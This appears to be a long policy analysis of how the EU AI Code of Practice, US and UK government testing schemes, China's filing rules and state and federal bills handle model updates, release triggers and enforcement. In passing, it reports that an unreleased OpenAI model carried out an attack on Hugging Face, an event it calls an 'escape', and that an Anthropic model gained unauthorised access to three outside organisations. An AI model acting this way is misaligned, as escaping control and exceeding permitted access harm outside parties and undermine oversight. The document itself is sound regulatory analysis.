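In most of these cases the company has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update. But if the company deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must complete the full assessment and the new report before it puts the change on the market, though it may reuse earlier work that is still valid. It must then send the update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, although the 15-day extension is available here too.

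OpenAI's duties for the August version of Sol depended on whether it concluded that the new version "materially" undermined its July justification, a term the chapter's glossary does not define. If so, OpenAI had to complete a new assessment before launch. Otherwise, it did not have to send the AI Office an update at that point. Outsiders cannot tell which conclusion OpenAI reached, because its decision to repeat only some of its tests is consistent with both, and companies don't have to publish their full Model Reports.

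Measure 7.6 partly addresses the problem Kwon and Casper raised about gradual change through daily adjustments. The company has to check whether its original justification still holds, rather than whether the model differs much from the previous day's version, so many small changes can add up to a material one. Someone at the company still has to notice when this happens, and the trigger-point tests are probably more useful for that than the definition.

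Companies must also refresh the report on a schedule. If a model is among a signatory's most capable models on the market, the company must send an updated Model Report at least every six months, based on another full assessment. It can skip the refresh in any of three situations:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report.
- The company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
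- The model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk that the company has identified.

The exception for unchanged models is narrower than it looks, because the chapter omits the word "materially" there. Read literally, the exception excludes any model that has had even minor post-training, so the company must send a refresh even if it never considered any single change important enough for an update. The refresh would reveal some silent updates after the fact.

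The bigger problem is that flagship models may not last six months. If Sol's July release to paying users was also its first on the EU market, a refresh would be due around 9 January 2027, more than two weeks after the model's planned removal from ChatGPT. Sol may also no longer count among OpenAI's most capable models, since GPT-6 has been on sale since September. The refresh would matter more if a company built several numbered releases from one pre-training run, because the Commission would treat them as a single model.

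### The "similarly safe or safer" exemption

Appendix 2 of the chapter lets a company skip some of the work for a systemic risk if its model compares favorably with a "safe reference model" on that risk. This avoids wasting effort on testing every minor model as thoroughly as a new flagship.

To serve as a reference, a model must have completed the full assessment with acceptable results, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. The company must know the model well, as the chapter assumes the company does for any model it developed, and must have no other reason to think the risks are unacceptable. Models on the market before the Code was published can serve as references without the assessment. The experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most advanced models of that time.

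The new model must then meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way in which the risk could arise. The model must score no higher than the reference model on quick, up-to-date benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to that risk. And the company must not know of any difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. The company should leave a wide safety margin for measurement error, but it may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.

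If a model qualifies, the company doesn't have to use outside evaluators before launch, give independent evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, it is also exempt from the six-month refresh. The company must still give the AI Office a Model Report, with an explanation of why the model meets the conditions, so the regulator can check the comparison.

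The allowance for minor gains could let risk build up across versions. Suppose a company finds version B slightly more capable than version A and treats it as similarly safe. If B has completed the full assessment, it can become the reference for C, and C for D. Each step might be too small to matter, even though D is clearly more dangerous than A. The chapter does not require a company to always compare with the original, but the requirement to have no other grounds for concern should stop an honest company well before the end of such a chain. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

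### Who decides, and what the AI Office can check

Under the Code, as under SB 53, the company makes nearly every judgement first. It sets the trigger points and danger tiers, decides whether the risks are acceptable, writes the conditions under which its own reasoning would fail, and determines whether a change is material. If it writes those conditions vaguely, it has more discretion later.

An EU regulator, however, can question the company's answers. "Reasonable grounds" is an objective standard, so a company cannot defend itself just by saying it saw no need for an update. Signatories must keep a record of their key risk decisions and show it to the AI Office on request, along with detailed descriptions of their evaluations. The Model Report must also outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. Officials would then know roughly what kind of post-training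 to expect and could later ask why no update followed.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models before release. A company might dispute that, because the AI Act's definition leaves out models still in development.

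These rules do not require approval before launch. The AI Office gets the Model Report on launch day or later, and it normally learns of a change only if the company considers the change material or the six-month refresh applies. To find changes that a company considered minor, officials would have to test models repeatedly themselves. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. The experts who led the chapter's drafting had recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit alone.

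The Code covers a model's whole life, but less firmly after launch than before it. Every new model with systemic risk must have a full assessment when it is placed on the market, a date that outsiders can observe. The next assessment usually depends on the developer noticing a material change and admitting that it is material. This is still stronger than a duty to publish a report at release, because a wrong decision about an update can have consequences once the AI Office finds out.

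### Signatories and non-signatories

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to a March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant here. Meta refused to sign, the marketing news site PPC Land reported in 2025.

A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to obey the Act. The Commission expects it to explain how it complies by other means, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's point by point. The company may also face more requests for information, including about changes to its models, because the AI Office knows less about its methods. The Commission will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine.

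### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For that first year, it also promised to treat signatories that hadn't yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their safety duties. More than 30 companies received requests, some about safety and others about copyright, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers,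 which could help it learn of changes that companies do not report.

The safety requests soon focused on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and on an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), which quotes Regnier, adds that the Commission would not discuss which model versions were available in the EU, even though the EU's system is based on placement on the market.

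In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying Euronews reporting. By early December the AI Office was preparing formal cases against both companies. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the cases could open in December, though the decision might slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December.

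*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The doubt arises because the Act's definition excludes models still in development, as OpenAI's experimental models were. If some of them shared a pre-training run with a model already on sale, the Commission could argue that the Act applies, since it would regard them as the same model. Apart from the escape, it could also examine whether the companies had assessed and secured the models they do sell.

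The dates further complicate a case against OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, before the Commission's power to fine began. In its guidelines, the Commission refers to fining companies that are "not fully compliant" on 2 August 2026, so it could probably punish a failure that continued after that date more easily than the attack itself.

Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business news service Yicai, that Benifei urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious cyberattack after learning that its model was involved, and it can publish a blog post in the meantime, so the complaint doesn't show that OpenAI missed a deadline.

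### Monitoring of high-risk systems

Article 72 of the AI Act sets a separate monitoring duty for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The duty applies to finished systems, not to the general-purpose models inside them. The provider of a high-risk system must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. The maker of a hiring tool built on GPT-5.6 could therefore be monitoring the tool under Article 72 while OpenAI monitors the model under the Code.

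Article 72 is binding law, whereas Measure 3.5 applies only to companies that choose to sign. But Article 72 will have little practical effect for some time, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules it depends on. According to Gao, an amending law called the AI Omnibus moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

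## Government testing before release: voluntary agreements, filing rules and proposed mandates

Under the state laws and the EU Code, companies do most of the testing and then report on it. Governments also test models themselves before release. American and British officials can do this mainly because companies agree to it, while China requires a security assessment before many chatbots open to the public. Several bills in the US Congress would make testing compulsory there too.

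### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main civilian testing unit. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier agreements, which the government has since renegotiated.

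According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate a model before and after its public release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often give CAISI a version with reduced or no safeguards. An ordinary version might refuse to write attack code, and testers would then learn little about what the model could do for someone who got past the refusal. But tests of a version with reduced safeguards can't show how well the safeguards work in the version customers receive.

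Staff from other agencies can take part in the tests, some of which can run in classified settings. Classified testing is probably the government's biggest advantage over a company's own testers, because officials can use secret information about weapons or cyberattacks that they couldn't share with a private lab.

NIST announced no minimum testing period, no rule about which checkpoint a company must supply, and no duty to wait for the results before release. The agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so if CAISI finds a problem, the company decides what to fix and when to launch.

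In their original agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI promised the government access to "major new models" before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. That wording plainly covers the July launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI could reasonably have argued that it did not cover the August update. The Research Service also notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

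CAISI has nevertheless shared some findings about models publicly. In June 2026 the White House issued a directive curbing CAISI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites Wall Street Journal reporting. By then the administration was building a second testing scheme, with the National Security Agency (NSA) in the central role.

### Executive Order 14409

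President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. The order covers much less than CAISI's agreements, because it is concerned only with what a model can do in cybersecurity. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out how the testing should work:

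1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The NSA's director decides how high a model must score to become a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
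4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who will get the model early, partly to help them protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end at the first release to outside partners, which may come well before the public launch. If the scheme had existed in time for GPT-5.6, the period would have ended with the limited preview in June, not the July launch. This makes sense for cybersecurity because a partner's staff could misuse or leak a model before the public sees it.

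The order sets a maximum of thirty days, so a company that hands over a model for two days is still within its terms. The full thirty days would give officials about as long as the 20 business days described in the EU Code as suitable for most risks.

The order imposes no penalty or restriction for a high score. Its practical benefit is that defenders can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have it. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify for this process.

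Agencies had 60 days to work out the details. On 3 August, a White House official said the framework was complete but did not say how officials would report results or what measures they would use (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters). The next day, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies would see the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) covered the criticism that followed.

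In *The Many Open Questions*, a mid-October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers and who is allowed to read it. The framework was still unpublished at the time. The published order mentions models "under development" and new releases but has no rule for a model that changes later. Outsiders can't tell whether the secret framework fills that gap.

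### How voluntary the American scheme is

Section 3 of the order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic withdrew both from the market.

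Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The limits ended after about two weeks. When reporters described this as a green light, a White House official objected, "No such permission is required or granted," and added that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

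The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a de facto licensing regime and contradict the order. The second claim goes too far, because the disclaimer limits only what Section 3 authorises. Export controls rest on other law, and Section 5 of the order expressly preserves agencies' existing powers.

The first part is more convincing. After Anthropic had lost its market, OpenAI could hardly have treated a request from the same government as optional. But an ordinary licensing law would specify what standard a company had to meet, who would decide, and how to appeal. OpenAI had none of that when it limited GPT-5.6. The export controls also applied to models that Anthropic had already released, so getting a model through launch did not protect the company from later intervention.

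The administration has since asked developers for more. In October its AI task force told them that they must report security incidents. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies in an accord with the task force are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. These commitments fall due on fixed dates, whether or not a company is about to release anything.

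### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and the risk of misuse. Leading labs have let the institute test models before release, but no British law requires them to, and the institute can't stop a launch.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and gave a second reason: "Because they're American companies".

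Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, explaining that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have access.

The administration reversed its request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and both companies did not immediately comment. American developers can again give the institute early access, but the episode exposed a weakness in voluntary testing, because a foreign government's request was enough to cut off the institute's access to a new model, regardless of the companies' good faith.

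A British statute would have helped only partly. Parliament could bar a company from selling a model in Britain until the institute had tested it, but could not easily make an American company hand over a model it offered only to Americans.

### China's assessment and filing rules

China has had a compulsory scheme since August 2023. Article 17 of its Interim Measures for generative AI requires providers of public services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, this covers most general chatbots. The measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so here too the duties depend on release and don't cover internal deployment.

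The provider applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can test the model themselves before the national office makes the final decision. Unlike CAISI or the British institute, the regulator can keep a service off the market by declining to accept the filing. A company that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed usually completes a simpler local registration.

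The assessment differs from the American and British tests in both content and legal force. A technical standard from 2024, TC260-003, lists 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and infringement of people's rights. The provider must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. The last requirement, which few Western rules share, is a good idea because a company could otherwise pass by making its chatbot refuse almost everything. However, a model could meet all of these requirements and still be capable of skilled hacking.

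China's rules are also more explicit about later changes. Under the 2022 rules on algorithms, a provider has ten working days to amend its filing if the details change. Under the 2024 standard, a provider should repeat its own security assessment after an "important" update. The standard has no numerical test for importance, so providers have much the same discretion as developers in California have in interpreting "substantially modified".

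| Scheme | Event that testing is tied to | After the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | public availability | CAISI can assess released models, with the company's cooperation |
| Executive Order 14409 | first access for trusted partners | no separate rule in the published order |
| UK AI Security Institute | release, if the company agrees | a new test needs the company's agreement again |
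| China | launch of a public service | repeat self-assessment after an important update, amended filing within ten working days |

### Bills that would make testing compulsory

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the oldest of the current American proposals, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill defines "deploy" as releasing a system, selling it or otherwise providing access to it outside the developer's custody. Unlike the state laws' definition, this one has no exception for access given mainly for evaluation, so sending an early copy to an outside laboratory might count as deployment.

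The bill's ban applies only to developers that don't cooperate, and models don't have to pass any test. The treatment of updates is therefore uncertain. A developer that keeps cooperating could lawfully release new versions, and the department would decide how often to test them.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and "any subsequent substantial modification". A model that starts below the threshold could therefore come under the act through later training. If a model was over the threshold from the start, any duty to retest it after more training would have to come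 from another clause.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two stronger bills as well. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares all three. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation scheme and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

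Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing scheme, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent verification organisations to examine the models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models against government standards before both internal and external deployment. On-site evaluators would also be much better placed to notice a modified version of a model than officials who wait for the company to send one. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Most provisions would take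 effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

A workable law that requires a licence for release would have to specify which updates need fresh approval, because the word "release" doesn't make that clear. Requiring approval for every new version would force officials to process a constant stream of small changes. But if only new models need approval, a developer can get a modest model approved and improve it afterwards.

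Support for compulsory testing has spread beyond safety groups. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for national rules with "pre-deployment evaluation gates", independent assessment and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). That month, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws, unlike the three later bills (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal testing role (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

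### Objections to a mandate

Of the objections to pre-release testing, delay has changed policy most visibly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reports that Trump pulled an earlier draft of the executive order in May, partly over concerns about its longer review window. That window was reportedly 90 days. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes the cut to 30 days as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

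The difference between a 90-day and a 30-day wait matters when models are available only briefly. The longer wait is more than half the time that GPT-5.6 Sol is due to be in ChatGPT, and the shorter one is less than a fifth of it. Officials can also run their tests while the company finishes its own, which might delay the launch by only a few days or not at all.

This reply works less well for updates. If every version needed a 30-day review, OpenAI would have had to submit the August version of Sol two days before the July version went on sale. A mandate that covers updates therefore needs a quick check for minor changes, even if that check misses some changes that turn out to matter.

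Some critics worry more about regulatory capture, in which regulated companies end up steering their regulator. The secret framework is open to this suspicion because officials designed it with developers and only participants can read it. OpenAI's support for a mandate could be sincere and still serve its interests, because a large company can afford evaluations more easily than a new rival can.

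In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups replied that the government must set the standards itself, with mandatory, independent audits before both internal and external deployment. That would reduce the companies' influence, but it could give officials too much power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. There are also no published criteria for choosing trusted partners.

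The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would judge. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, and cleared agencies would keep the final decision. The Federation admits that another layer of review takes time, but considers the delay manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and qualified staff.

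Those staff would also help with the third problem, that governments may not have enough people to do the work. CAISI's appropriation is $15 million a year. In a June 2026 question-and-answer document, Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) proposed $100 million, along with special authority to pay technical experts above normal government rates. The increase was part of a framework that would have moved the three states' frontier laws to the federal level. Without a similar increase, a mandate could make matters worse. CAISI now tests what it can, but under a licensing law a shortage of testers would either delay releases or lead officials to approve models after a cursory look.

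In February 2024 Britain's Conservative government thought it was too early to legislate on AI. It accepted that every country would eventually need AI laws, but wanted the risks to be better understood first. It feared that rules written too early would miss the real dangers, go out of date quickly and hold back innovation. Labour won the election that July on a promise of binding regulation for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but companies were still giving the institute access voluntarily in September 2026.

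There was a good case for waiting to legislate in 2024, when government testers had little experience and a statute might have fixed poor tests in law. But that case depends on officials continuing to learn by testing new models, and in September British testers could not get access to Mythos 5.1. A short law that guaranteed access and left the choice of tests to the institute would address most of the 2024 objection, because the institute could revise its tests without going back to Parliament.

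## Why lawmakers chose release, and how hard the choice is to change

Nearly every scheme described so far makes something fall due when outsiders get access to a model. Legislators have seldom said why they picked that moment. The case for it seems to rest on four premises:

- People outside the company face most of the risk only once they can reach the model.
- Release is a public event with a date.
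- Before release the developer can still hold the model back, and it has a reason to cooperate.
- A test at that moment describes the model people will use.

The Hugging Face attack is an obvious objection to the premise about outsiders, because OpenAI had not released the models behind it. The premise about testing is hard to defend when a model changes after launch, as GPT-5.6 Sol did within four weeks. The claims about a public date and the developer's position are each only partly true, though they seem stronger than the other two.

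### A public event with a date

Companies have to announce their products to win customers, so journalists and watchdogs know the day a flagship model goes on sale and can check whether a report came with it. That is how the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI within days of the GPT-5.3-Codex launch. By contrast, SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have imposed its first duties before training began, and perhaps only the company and its suppliers of computing power would have known that date.

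California's legislators cared about this kind of visibility. The statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the yearly review of who the law covers to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify and that let a company determine its status before it trains or deploys a model. The statute gives no similar instruction for "deploy", even though deployment can be hard to verify. A developer can deploy a model by giving it to one customer under a confidential contract, and nobody else may ever learn the date. The transparency report must include a release date, but that doesn't help if the company never publishes the report.

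Release is a good public date for a new flagship model, but it works poorly for most other things developers do with models. In a staged launch, it can be unclear which stage counts as the release. GPT-5.6's legal release date, for example, depended on whether the limited preview in June was mainly for evaluation. For updates, release mostly fails as a public date, because a new version triggers the duty only if it is "substantially modified", and the developer makes that judgement first.

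### Whether the developer can still hold back

Before release, a company can add safeguards, delay the launch or cancel it. This matters most for open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are out. If a model runs on the company's own servers, the company can still act after launch, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Mythos and Fable from the market. Withdrawal disrupts customers and can't undo what they have already done with the model, so an earlier check is still better, but its advantage is smaller than for open weights.

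A release trigger can encourage cooperation because a company that wants to sell a model will accept many demands from anyone who can delay the sale. OpenAI, for example, accepted limits on GPT-5.6 that it disliked. But this leverage exists only if someone has the power to delay a release, and SB 53 gives no one that power. California has therefore adopted the release trigger without gaining this leverage, which is one of the best reasons to use it.

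Launch is also a bad time to ask a company to assess its own model candidly. By then it has paid for the training run, which for a model covered by SB 1047 meant more than $100 million in computing power, and it may have promised customers a release date. Changing plans before training is much cheaper, but there is no finished model to test. SB 1047 addressed this by requiring plans and security measures before training, and tests afterwards.

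### Where the trigger came from

Duties at the point of sale are much older than AI. Since 1938, American drug makers have had to give regulators safety evidence before selling a new drug. The EU's phrase "placing on the market" comes from its general product law. The European Commission's Blue Guide on product rules explains that the phrase applies to each individual item, not to a design. If a manufacturer alters its toaster in August, each altered toaster is placed on the market separately and must comply on the day it is placed there.

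When a manufacturer redesigns a physical product, it places new units on the market, so each redesign gets a fresh check under product law almost automatically. A company places a hosted model on the market once and then changes what everyone is already using, without producing new units. Some of those fresh checks were therefore lost when the EU applied the concept of placing on the market to models.

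The other source is the industry's own promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House to test their systems before release and to publish reports on significant new public releases. Neither promise mentioned training milestones or internal use. A separate promise, to protect the weights of unreleased models, applied before release.

The companies' first safety frameworks went further. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to testing after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, even during a training run. It also required tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools, and included misuse by people inside the company among the risks of using a model. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, published that December, called for new tests whenever effective computing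 power more than doubled. It set one risk limit for releasing a model and a higher one for continuing to develop it.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. The text refers to the whole life of a model but has no specific commitment on internal use.

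Governments had also tried a trigger that came before release. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump later revoked, required companies to report planned and ongoing training of models above 10^26 operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, traces the high computing thresholds in American bills to that order. SB 53 kept the number to determine who is covered, but does not require a report when a model is trained.

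Legislators had several triggers to choose from, and release burdened companies least. According to SB 53's findings, major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, and under the law they can use an ordinary system card as a transparency report. Training milestones still create a duty in one case. If a large developer promises in its own framework to test during training, California can enforce that promise.

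### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) would have required developers to do three things before starting to train a covered model: secure it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down fully, and publish a safety protocol. The protocol would have had to be specific enough for a third party to check whether the developer had followed it.

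The developer had to meet the next duties before using the model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, or making it available to others. It had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not use or release the model.

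This treated internal deployment the same as release. A company had to finish the assessment before using a new model to write software for its own staff. The bill seems to have become stricter on this point as it moved through the legislature. The June 2024 version banned only commercial or public use of a dangerous model, according to the summary in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024).

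SB 1047's duties also applied to "derivatives" of a model, which included copies with new tools or other software attached. Fine-tuning beyond a set amount of computing power and cost produced a new covered model. Not every derivative may have needed its own tests, because the clause required an assessment of "the covered model", so OpenAI might have argued that its July work on Sol was enough for August.

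The Assembly committee thought these requirements "not onerous", partly because they broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. Trade associations opposed the bill. CSIS describes the shutdown requirement as one of the bill's most controversial provisions and found no such requirement in the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could create "a false sense of security" if smaller ones proved just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and wasn't based on evidence about where AI was heading. He didn't mention the bill's duties before training or its coverage of internal use.

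SB 53 doesn't fit these reasons well. It still singles out the biggest developers, keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a revenue test for its main duties, but it drops the early timing, which Newsom hadn't criticised. The most likely explanation is that the law's purpose changed. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended transparency, outside evaluation and reporting of harms, in part because there was too little evidence to settle how large the risks were. Wiener then wrote a disclosure law. Once the main duty was to publish a report, release was the natural time to require it, because the public has an obvious interest in a report on a model it can use.

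The release date wasn't the only possible trigger, though. The California Assembly committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, describes a version of the bill that still required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, on a schedule they had to specify in days. That version also required a fuller release report. If a launch would pose a catastrophic risk, the company had to explain why it was going ahead. It also had to disclose how long outside testers had had the model and what limits it had placed on them.

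Lawmakers had removed those provisions by September. A second committee analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the cuts they made "to address opposition concerns". They replaced the internal-use assessments with confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services, dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They didn't need to narrow the definition of "deploy", because the July text already limited it to third-party access, with the exception for development and evaluation.

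### New York's two texts

New York's legislators at first chose a broader trigger than release. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the bill that passed in June 2025, defined "deploy" as using a model or making it foreseeably available to others. It made exceptions for training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with the law. The phrase "other frontier models" appeared only in the exception for evaluation, which suggests that using one model to help build the next would have counted as deployment.

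Before deploying a model, a large developer had to publish a safety protocol, record its tests in enough detail to repeat them, and put safeguards in place. It could not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The first text also counted as a safety incident any case where a model acted on its own, without a user's request, and gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. That would probably have covered an attack like the one on Hugging Face, even if the developer had not released the model.

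The original act was weaker than the amended one in one respect. It required developers to review their protocol every year and account for changed capabilities, but releasing a modified version triggered no duty. The amended act includes California's clause on substantially modified versions.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
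|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duty before training | yes | no | no | no |
| Safety duty before internal use | yes | no, but periodic confidential summaries | yes | no, but periodic confidential summaries |
| Ban on unreasonable risk | on use and release | none | on use and release | none |
| Modified versions | derivatives covered | new report if substantially modified | yearly review only | new report if substantially modified |

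Governor Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the bill's entire text with SB 53's. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, reported that this went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had asked. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president had scared the governor, which is weak evidence of her motive. Hochul's office replied that donations play no part in its decisions.

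Legislators won back some provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the new oversight office, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). They did not win back the ban or the part of the definition of "deploy" that covered the developer's own use.

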